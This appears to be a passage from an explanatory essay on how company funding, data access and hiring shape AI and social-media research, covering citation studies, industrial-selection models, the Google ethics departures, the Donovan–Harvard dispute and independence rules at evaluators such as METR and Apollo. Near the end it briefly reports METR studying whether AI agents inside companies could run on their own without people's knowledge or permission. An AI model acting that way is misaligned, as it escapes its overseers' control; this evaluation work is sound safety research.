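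Young and colleagues are most troubled by a paper auditing the software that Pymetrics sells for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to do the audit and decided which questions it would cover. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The paper, which FAccT published in 2021, disclosed all of this, but Pymetrics has advertised its software as "independently audited". The company isn't on Abdalla and Abdalla's list and few people would call it big tech, so a count of big tech ties would miss this paper.

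### Papers that companies paid for

In December 2025, Gnewuch and Ruas published an analysis of company funding for 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, based on the papers' funding acknowledgements. Although their title refers to "Big Tech", they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. By this measure, company funding is fairly rare. It rose from 4 per cent of papers in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year they covered. They suspect it fell because companies had begun to publish more of their work on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4.

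The table compares the papers companies funded with the rest.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Publicly funded papers had more than four times as many as papers with no acknowledged funding, so having a funder may matter more than who the funder is. Some of the companies' advantage probably comes from papers that introduce tools such as PyTorch, a software library that Meta created and AI researchers widely use and cite.

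Gnewuch and Ruas put more emphasis on another comparison, in which 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of publicly funded papers and 2 per cent of the rest. These percentages are misleading because each group had a different threshold for "highly cited". The threshold was the group's h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The 4,801 company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, which gives the 12 per cent. A company-funded paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

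They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. Squaring the correlation shows that funding type accounts for about 1.8 per cent of the variation in citations, not the 13.3 per cent they state. Funding type is therefore a weak predictor of how often a paper will be cited.

The study's other two findings, on insularity and recency, are weaker than its title suggests. To measure insularity, Gnewuch and Ruas took the share of references in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. The same measure gave bigger differences for publicly funded and unfunded papers. The comparison is a little unfair to those two groups, since they are much larger and have more of their own papers to cite, but it is little evidence that company-funded research is unusually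 closed. Company-funded papers also cited work that was on average 0.13 years, or about seven weeks, newer than the work publicly funded papers cited.

Acknowledgements also leave out a lot of support, so the 9 per cent is best read as a minimum. Authors forget to thank funders, and they may not mention free computing power or early access to a model. A paper by Google employees that acknowledges no grant would count as unfunded, even though Google paid their salaries.

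### Ties that papers don't mention

The clearest evidence of how many ties go unreported comes from research on social media, where outside scientists also depend on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (January 2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted funding, a job or a joint paper with an employee as a tie if it fell within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare their interests.

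Public records showed ties in 49 per cent of the papers, but the papers' own affiliations, declarations and acknowledgements showed ties in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought the authors should have disclosed. Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

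Joint papers were the most common kind of tie, followed by funding. Some authors may not have thought of a paper they wrote with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier as a competing interest. The public records were very incomplete, so the true share of papers with ties could be well above 49 per cent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited these papers and could trace only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor in public sources.

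Only 21 per cent of the authors had a tie, but half the papers had at least one such author. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years each author had spent working with or receiving money from each company. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total, and one author had 33 of these "company-years". Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

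Those leading figures also judge other people's work. A third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30 per cent of the 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named. None of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. If the anonymous reviewers were similar, about 80 per cent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with ties. That's a big assumption, because named reviewers may not be typical. The study's authors also declare a few ties. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and one worked on a project with a $50,000 Meta grant.

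Papers with ties to big tech received about twice as much attention as other papers, in citations, news coverage and policy documents. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, but rare in research on how the platforms themselves behave, where a company would have more to fear from the results.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable audit of AI research, and social media researchers may not be typical. But similar omissions do occur in AI research. Casper and colleagues examined an article in which 17 experts called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strict AI rules. Five of the experts, including Meta's vice president of AI research and the co-founders of several AI start-ups, had company roles that the article didn't list. A note was later added to the article disclosing that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't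 name those affiliations.

### Models and computing power

Companies dominate AI model building far more than AI publishing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. OpenAI produced 19.

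Computing power is the main reason AI research has ties to big tech. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022 and now equals about 17 million Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest cloud companies are driving most of that growth, and industry trained the models that used the most computing power.

Even researchers who would never accept a grant are nearly always studying a company's product when they study the most capable models. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 models through online interfaces they control, and kept the training code private for 80.

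### Why a tie is not evidence of bias

The citation gap that Gnewuch and Ruas found might have arisen because companies fund researchers who are already highly cited. If a company gave grants to the ten most cited researchers in a field of a hundred, their papers would get far more citations than everyone else's even if the money made no difference to their work. Anyone comparing the two groups afterwards could easily conclude that the money had increased their influence.

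The same thing can happen with opinions. If a company prefers to fund people who already believe that better software can make AI fair, its grantees will recommend better software, even though none of them has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether ties to companies help scientists become prominent or companies seek out scientists who already are. They also can't tell whether companies change researchers' interests or choose researchers whose interests already suit them.

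Bosten and Kleinberg call every company affiliation a conflict of interest, meaning only that the researcher has an interest that could interfere with their judgement. They say such a conflict isn't necessarily a problem. They suggest comparing the same people's work before and after they join a company. This would be much better evidence of influence than a count of ties, although people may also change jobs because their interests have already shifted. Even if companies only pick researchers who already agree with them, their money can still affect which research gets done.

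## How can company money shape research without changing any result?

A company can influence what everyone else learns about its products even if it pays only honest scientists and never asks them to alter a number. It can help decide which questions scientists ask, who has enough money to answer them, and which answers reach a journal. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies do this. Most of its examples concern social media, particularly Meta, so the case that the same happens in AI research rests partly on analogy.

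### Choosing the question

A company can draw attention away from its product by paying for good research on something else. Coca-Cola funded studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but someone who read mostly studies of this kind would underestimate the harm from sugar and cigarettes, even if every study were correct.

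The tobacco companies chose carefully which research topics to fund. Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote the Grey Hoodie study, said in Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) that more lawyers than scientists helped distribute the industry's research money. The lawyers knew which findings could hurt the companies. When a smoker sued, they could also show the jury a list of the universities and medical schools the industry had supported.

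Technology companies have often supported research on what users do wrong. In 2015 Facebook published a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Nudges may well help, but researchers can't learn from studying them whether a differently designed feed would have spread fewer falsehoods. The companies may have wanted to distract from their algorithms, but access to data could also explain the pattern. They released some data on what users posted and very little on how their algorithms worked, so even a researcher with no company money would have found users easier to study.

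Ethics research has a similar problem. In *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues worry that company-funded institutes will ask how to use self-driving cars accountably and stop asking whether we need them. They tell a story, loosely based on other scholars' work, about a doctoral student who joins a project with a large technology firm to study responsible uses of AI in government. Nobody censors him, but his topic already assumes that the government will use AI.

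### Choosing how to measure

Researchers who have settled on a question still have to decide what to measure and how strong the evidence must be. In a 2010 paper on well-being, Facebook used a 10 per cent threshold for statistical significance instead of the usual 5 per cent. A later experiment, which academics ran with Meta, found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform during the 2020 election campaign. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5 per cent, or 7.6 per cent after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The effect therefore didn't count as significant under the experiment's 5 per cent threshold, though it would have under the one Facebook used in 2010.

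Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat this as a double standard, which is a little unfair. Different teams wrote the two papers many years apart, and the correction is good practice when researchers test many outcomes. A company that was regularly strict about harms and lenient about benefits would mislead people, but two papers aren't enough to show that Meta does this.

Twitter's test of its crowd-sourced fact-checks is a better example. Its researchers measured how sharing of a post changed after a note appeared on it, and found a meaningful drop. But most of the sharing had happened before the note arrived. If they had counted all the sharing, the notes would have looked much less effective. Both measurements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the published one would overestimate the notes' effect.

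### Choosing the researchers

A funder can also choose which scientists to support and leave the questions and methods entirely to them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how this went wrong with a group of heart drugs.

An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s it seemed plausible that suppressing it with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could sometimes make the problem worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, while other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, looked at whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

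Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. They kept funding Morganroth, whose views hadn't changed since before he received their money. Researchers like Morganroth published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s even some scientists without company money were using the quick test. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased a patient's chance of dying. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

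Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. To check that it could work without any bias, even unconscious bias, they built a computer model in which money has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs. Twenty simulated scientists repeatedly choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the drug 45 per cent, but each scientist measures success differently, so the drug looks better with some methods than with others.

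In every round, the scientists try whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own and their colleagues' results, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Occasionally someone leaves and a newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist. The chance of copying a particular scientist is proportional to the number of trials that scientist runs.

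In the model, the company funds any scientist whose method makes the drug's success rate look more than three percentage points better than it is. Its money pays for 20 or 100 trials per round on top of the 50 to 100 the scientist would otherwise run. This funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants had a stronger effect. If all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so its money made no difference. But when methods varied widely, many groups reached the wrong answer even without the company.

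### An invented example

For a simpler example, suppose that 100 labs study whether an AI product harms its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use a method that reports harm 70 per cent of the time, and the other half use one that reports it 30 per cent of the time. Harm is then reported in 35 papers from the first half and 15 from the second, or 50 per cent of the total.

A funder now doubles the output of the labs using the 30 per cent method. They publish 100 papers, of which 30 report harm. The other labs still publish 50, of which 35 do. The share reporting harm is 65 out of 150, or 43 per cent. Every lab uses the same method as before, but someone who counts papers will think the evidence of harm has weakened.

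Suppose new labs then gradually replace the old ones and choose methods in proportion to the published papers that used them. Two thirds of the papers used the 30 per cent method, so two thirds of the new labs adopt it, and the funder doubles their output too. The table shows two generations, with rounded figures.

| Stage | Labs using the 70% method | Labs using the 30% method | Papers from each group | Papers reporting harm |
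|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 50% |
| After the funding | 50 | 50 | 50 and 100 | 43% |
| First new generation | 33 | 67 | 33 and 133 | 38% |
| Second new generation | 20 | 80 | 20 and 160 | 34% |

If this continued, the share would approach 30 per cent, because almost every lab would end up using the method the funder prefers.

The example doesn't show which method is right. If the product harms few people, the funder's money has made the published research more accurate. Evidence that a company selected its researchers is therefore a reason to examine their methods, not proof that their conclusions are false. In the heart-drug case, only a trial that counted deaths showed that the companies had backed the wrong method.

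### When selection fails

Industrial selection works only when scientists in a field disagree about methods, a funder can tell which methods suit it, and publishing more brings more influence. It works best on readers who count papers. Someone who sorted the papers in the example by method would find that each of the two groups reported harm as often as before.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, thought Holman and Bruner's model gave the company too much of an advantage by letting it know in advance what each scientist's method would tend to find. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge and learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists to support. It still disrupts the scientific consensus, and does so more easily when the scientists' methods are more varied. This is a problem for philosophers of science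 who recommend a variety of methods as protection against bias.

However, their model makes things easy for the company because the scientists in it revise their beliefs using only the results of funded research. When the company is the only funder, it controls all the new evidence. Real companies seldom have that much power over a field, although a company that owns the only data on its product may come close.

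Public funding can reverse the effect or make it worse, depending on who gets it. In the invented example, a public funder could bring the share back from 43 to 50 per cent by doubling the output of the labs using the 70 per cent method. But if it rewarded the most productive labs, as many funders do, it would double the output of those the company already supports, and the share would drop to 38 per cent at once. In Holman and Bruner's model, merit-based public grants also made the bias worse, because company money had made its recipients look more deserving. Public grants helped when the funder ignored any work the company had paid for.

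A public funder that wanted to do this would need to know which work that was. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that it could, because scientists' disclosures are so unreliable. The audit that found many undisclosed ties in social media research supports their doubt. They suggest awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. In their model, random funding made it much harder for the company to mislead the field. In the invented example, a lottery that paid for 50 extra papers from each group would raise the share only from 43 to 46 per cent, so it would reduce the company's influence but not remove it.

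The closest parallel in technology research is probably the collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 election. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta, and they could choose their team only from people who had worked with Meta's earlier data-sharing programme, Social Science One. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta influenced who could take part, but these arrangements alone don't show that it preferred people whose methods would make it look good.

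### Data and computing power

A company can sometimes shape research without funding anyone, because researchers can't study its product without its help. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data. They cut back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data, and have since restricted access further. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, and X told some academics to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month.

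Researchers who still have access work under the company's conditions. They typically have to delete any post that the company has removed. This protects users' privacy but leaves too little of the worst material in the data. They also depend on the company for accurate data. Academics in Social Science One waited almost two years for theirs, and had published several papers before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing. There is no sign that Meta left them out on purpose.

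In a current project with Meta, four labs are to receive data on teenagers' use of its platforms. They can study how long teenagers spend online, but they are not allowed to study what the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. If the outside labs find no harm, people may be reassured about content that the labs could not examine.

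A company can also change its product during a study. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while academics were studying the 2020 election, and the resulting papers didn't mention these measures when first published. Meta had good reason to restrict such content around an election, but reviewers didn't know that the academics were studying a platform with less harmful content than usual.

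AI researchers depend on companies for computing power, models and data. Outsiders can test how a finished model behaves, but they often can't retrain it to find out which part of the training caused that behaviour, because companies seldom release their training code.

Donated equipment can create dependence too. Katie Paul, director of the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, discussed donated virtual reality headsets in Marketplace's *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?* (2024). A university that couldn't otherwise afford the headsets builds courses and research around them, then has to keep acquiring more. Paul thinks companies do this deliberately, but the university would be just as dependent if the gift were purely generous. A lab that builds its work on donated computing time could become dependent in the same way.

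### Hiring, and permission to publish

Researchers who join a company usually get better data but lose the right to publish freely. Scientists in the technology industry generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to submit a paper. These restrictions can keep findings from the public. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents showing that the company's own staff had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health and found some of them harmful. University researchers with the same findings would normally have tried to publish them.

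More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children who use its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta had deleted and edited evidence, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Editing evidence, if it happened, goes further than influencing which results come out. The alleged legal advice is subtler because, if researchers followed it, Meta would have no findings from that data to suppress.

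Companies that review papers before publication can also hold back the disappointing ones. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech had fallen substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. But Facebook had acted during a surge of hate speech in 2020, and hate speech later fell on every platform, so at least part of the drop might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed or backfired. If a company tries 20 useless measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to work. The company can then publish that study without falsifying anything.

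The best-known dispute over such a review in AI led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Less visibly, some company researchers return to universities with publications based on data no rival could get. This helps them win senior posts, where they review other people's papers and edit journals. They may do this fairly and still favour the kind of research they know best.

### Self-censorship

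Researchers who depend on a company may avoid upsetting it even if it never asks them to. For example, someone who gets official data from a platform may decide not to publish a study based on scraped data (data collected automatically from public pages) in case the platform cuts off their access. Lawsuits give others reason to be careful. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech under Elon Musk's ownership.

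Researchers seldom announce the papers they decided not to write, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The best evidence is what they say about themselves and their colleagues. In The Washington Post's *Big Tech funds the very people who are supposed to hold it* (2023), two dozen professors said that companies use their control of money and data as "soft power", slowing research and creating tension between academics and their universities.

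### Joan Donovan and Harvard

A university may also restrain a researcher to please a donor, as Joan Donovan says Harvard did to her. Donovan, who studies misinformation, led a research project at Harvard's Kennedy School from 2018. Her lawyers state in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023) that she never took money or data from technology companies for her research. If her account is right, refusing company money didn't protect her, because her employer still wanted to please its donors.

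In October 2021 Donovan obtained the documents Haugen had leaked and planned to put them in a public archive. Later that month she discussed them with a group of the school's supporters, including Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications. She says he angrily disputed her reading of the documents and dominated the meeting. In December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a centre on AI.

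Donovan says that Douglas Elmendorf, the school's dean, stopped her hiring and fundraising in August 2022 and told her she did not have academic freedom. She says the school later barred her from holding public events. She also points out that Elmendorf is an old friend of Sheryl Sandberg, formerly Meta's second most senior executive. Donovan's project closed in August 2023, and she moved to Boston University.

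Harvard says that Donovan was staff and that only faculty may lead research projects at the Kennedy School. In *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023), a spokesman said the school had looked for a professor to take over the project, failed to find one, and given the project more than a year to wind down. He said that Donovan was not fired and that most of her team stayed in other roles. Columbia Journalism Review noted that none of the $500 million went to the Kennedy School and that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement.

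Harvard also published an archive of the documents, though Donovan says it was less ambitious and less open than the one she had planned. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions. The school made about 160, mostly to remove the names of junior employees and outsiders, according to its spokesman (Bajak, 2023, *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*). Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who ran the archive, said Meta had no influence over it and that Donovan's disclosure was full of falsehoods.

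A 2024 investigation by the Chronicle of Higher Education cast doubt on parts of Donovan's account. HotAir's *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024), a hostile blog post, quotes the report at length. In a recording of the October meeting, Schrage says he disagrees with much of the discussion, but he speaks for only three minutes and never mentions the leaked documents. Donovan then answers for more than five minutes without interruption. Her lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the recording, but there is no evidence of this. Eleven former members of her project told the Chronicle they had seen no sign of pressure from Meta.

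Harvard's explanation also leaves some questions open. Donovan had led the project for almost four years before the dean told her it would close. She says that nobody mentioned the rule when she was hired and that Harvard routinely makes exceptions to it. She told Basken, in *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*, that the dean could appoint anyone he liked to run a project. The project already had a professor, Sweeney, as one of its two lead investigators, although she may not have wanted to run it.

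The public evidence fits an ordinary dispute over an employee's status better than it fits an intervention by Meta. Whistleblower Aid's chief executive has also made a weaker claim, that Harvard may have acted on its own initiative to protect Facebook's interests. This is harder to rule out, since it could be true even if nobody at Meta asked for anything, but it is also hard to confirm. Investigators could check whether the school closed other staff-led projects in the same years, and what the dean wrote about Donovan before August 2022.

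### The case for company money

Some research is impossible without a company's help. Suppose a change to a news feed raises voter turnout from 50 to 50.4 per cent, which could decide a close election. An experimenter would need about 245,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Few universities could pay for that, but Facebook once ran a voting experiment on 61 million people. Similarly, only a company or a very rich outsider can run experiments on how the largest AI models are trained.

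Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to end cooperation between academics and companies. They accept that it can give researchers data they couldn't otherwise get and help turn academic ideas into better products and policies.

Company money can also pay for very good research. Reviews of medical trials have found that sponsored trials are more likely to favour the sponsor, but that their methods are as sound as those of independent trials or better. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude that fraud can't explain the difference in results. A carefully run trial can still mislead in the sponsor's favour if, for example, it compares the sponsor's drug with the wrong dose of a rival. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite comparisons of sponsored and independent research on medicines, tobacco and sugar but none on AI, so the bias may not be as large there.

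Company-funded researchers do sometimes reach conclusions that hurt their sponsors. Several scientists funded by drug companies helped lead the trial that exposed the danger of the heart drugs, and Facebook's own employees found that Instagram could harm teenagers. But Winkle lost his contracts after he found a danger, and the public learned about the Instagram research only because someone leaked it. A company can tolerate critical findings and still make them less likely to be published or followed up.

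Most academics who study technology say that companies don't influence their work, according to The Washington Post. There is no good reason to think they are lying, and their testimony is evidence that companies rarely tell them what to conclude. It is much weaker evidence that companies don't choose whom to fund based on their views, because a scientist chosen that way would truthfully report that nobody had interfered, as could all 100 labs in the invented example.

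Researchers who refuse company money may also struggle to replace it. During the four years of the Biden administration, the US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation, some of which went to private companies, and it has since cut funding for this kind of research. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that had nothing to do with social harms, but if 1 per cent did, Meta spent more on studying them that year than the government spent on misinformation grants over the whole four years.

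## What rules of independence have researchers adopted?

Refusing company money became a norm in part of the AI ethics field after Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Some researchers then refused money only from Google, while others founded institutes intended to be entirely free of big tech. Organisations that test AI models have since written their own rules, which differ considerably because the testers need the companies' cooperation.

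### The departures from Google

Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of very large language models, with four Google colleagues and several outsiders. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the emails in which she and her superior gave their accounts. In hers, sent to an internal mailing list, Gebru said she had warned the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, a senior manager told her to retract it by the following week. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them.

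Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that reviewers received the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it went to the conference before they had commented. He thought the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he had consulted about the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back.

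In both accounts Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, and the dispute is over whether that amounted to resigning. The dispute matters less for independence, because either way Google had blocked a paper criticising a technology important to its search business. Dean's objections may have been sincere. The FAccT conference accepted the paper a few months later, which suggests that it met the usual standard, although Gebru had co-founded FAccT and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs that year.

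Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, later announced that executives' performance grades would depend partly on diversity goals. NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that Dean had apologised in the same email for how he handled Gebru's exit.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Margaret Mitchell (USA)*, the citation for a whistleblowing award, says she was fired for publicly supporting Gebru. These explanations could both be true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against a critic.

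### Refusing Google's money

About a week after Gebru's departure, Rediet Abebe, a co-founder of Black in AI, told a panel at the NeurIPS conference that she would refuse Google funding. According to VentureBeat, she said that one person might be able to keep her work separate from her funders, but that if many researchers take money from the same source, there will be "a communal shift towards work that is serving that funding institution". Holman and Bruner found something similar in their model, where a company misled a whole field without changing any scientist's mind.

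Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google grant in November 2020 because he thought the company was building an excellent ethics team. In March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies introduce AI that detects emotions. He declined in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report, adds that his department had enough funding that he could do without the grant, and that he acknowledged many people couldn't afford to refuse.

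Google told CNN that it had awarded more than 6,500 grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. Refusals were evidently rare, but this count leaves out researchers who never applied because they disapproved of Google. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist in Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would no longer accept its money. He studies data storage, so the reaction had spread beyond AI ethics.

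In early March, FAccT also suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference. Its organisers said the sponsorship would not serve the community's interests and would impede the conference's strategic plan. But according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, they kept DeepMind, which has the same parent company, as a sponsor. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) jointly ended their sponsorships with Google. Their organisers also objected to the dismissal of another employee, April Christina Curley, and asked to meet Google's leaders.

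Most of these refusals were boycotts, which are meant to change a company's behavior and end if it changes. Stark told Google that he hoped to work with it again once it had addressed the harm, and the three groups said they would hold out until it did. Someone boycotting Google in 2021 could consistently have taken a grant from Microsoft. Abebe's argument is a better basis for a permanent rule because it applies even to a company that treats its staff perfectly.

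### Institutes outside the companies

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) promises research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence" and lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as founding funders. However, the announcement doesn't specify what funding DAIR would refuse.

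DAIR had raised $3.7 million by its launch and planned to earn more of its income by advising clients on AI ethics, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). Gebru wanted this income partly because she worried about depending on philanthropists. She wrote that if she antagonised a funder, her colleagues could also lose their jobs. But consulting can create the same problem if the clients are companies whose products the institute studies.

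The AI Now Institute, which works on AI policy, has accepted no money from corporate donors in any industry since mid-2022. This rule is simpler because the institute doesn't need to decide whether a chip manufacturer or an AI start-up counts as big tech.

### The rules side by side

Independence is harder for evaluators, who can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, whereas Apollo Research charges them for its work, on conditions set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and writes tests for models, also accepts company contracts and lists many of them in *Support Us*. The research institute Data & Society reviews each prospective donor under a policy described in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023).

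| Organisation | Refuses | Accepts | Discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | No category named at its launch | Foundation grants; planned to earn consulting fees | Founding funders |
| AI Now Institute | All corporate donations | Donations from other sources | Not part of this rule |
| Data & Society | Donors who conceal their identity from the institute; money that would interfere with its work | Gifts that pass its review | Donations over $10,000, tax forms and audited accounts |
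| FAccT (2021 decision) | Google's sponsorship that year | Sponsorship from other companies, including DeepMind | Names of sponsors |
| METR | Payment from AI companies; donations from staff at leading AI companies | Free model access and use; pooled donations; a European AI Office contract | Many of its funders; conflicts of interest it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Fees that depend on results; other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Market-rate fees for evaluations; outside investment | Its conflict-of-interest rules and main investors |
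| Epoch AI | No category named | Company contracts; invests in AI shares | Donations of $70,000 or more; industry sponsorship and data access |

A researcher at any of these organisations might call herself independent. At AI Now, that would mean her employer accepts no corporate donations, but at Apollo it would mean her employer takes payment from AI companies under conditions meant to protect its findings.

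### What refusing money leaves in place

An organisation that takes no money from a company can't lose its funding by displeasing that company. METR extends this protection by refusing donations from staff at leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Otherwise, an employee who had grown rich from shares in an AI developer could fund the evaluation of that developer's models.

But METR accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, for engineering and research as well as evaluations, which looks a lot like a grant in kind. METR could probably pay for some of this use, since by its own count it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can't buy access to an unreleased model that a company doesn't want to share.

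METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this dependence. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

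The companies had other kinds of control. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to the conclusions.

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though these might have helped people decide which to trust. METR stands by its conclusions, and publishing these terms gave readers a way to judge them. But METR took no payment from any of the four companies, so a ban on company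 money doesn't remove a company's influence over an evaluator.

### Paid evaluations and firewalls

Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger, more established industries. A client pays the market rate whatever Apollo finds, and can't also give Apollo a research grant or invest in it. Apollo also has a firewall, which keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

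These rules stop clients from paying extra for a good result and stop employees from judging companies whose shares they own. They don't remove the incentive to win the next contract. If an evaluator earns 40 per cent of its income from one developer, a harsh report might cost it next year's fee, even though this year's is fixed. Taking an employee who owns shares in the developer off the project wouldn't help, because all her colleagues' salaries depend on the same client.

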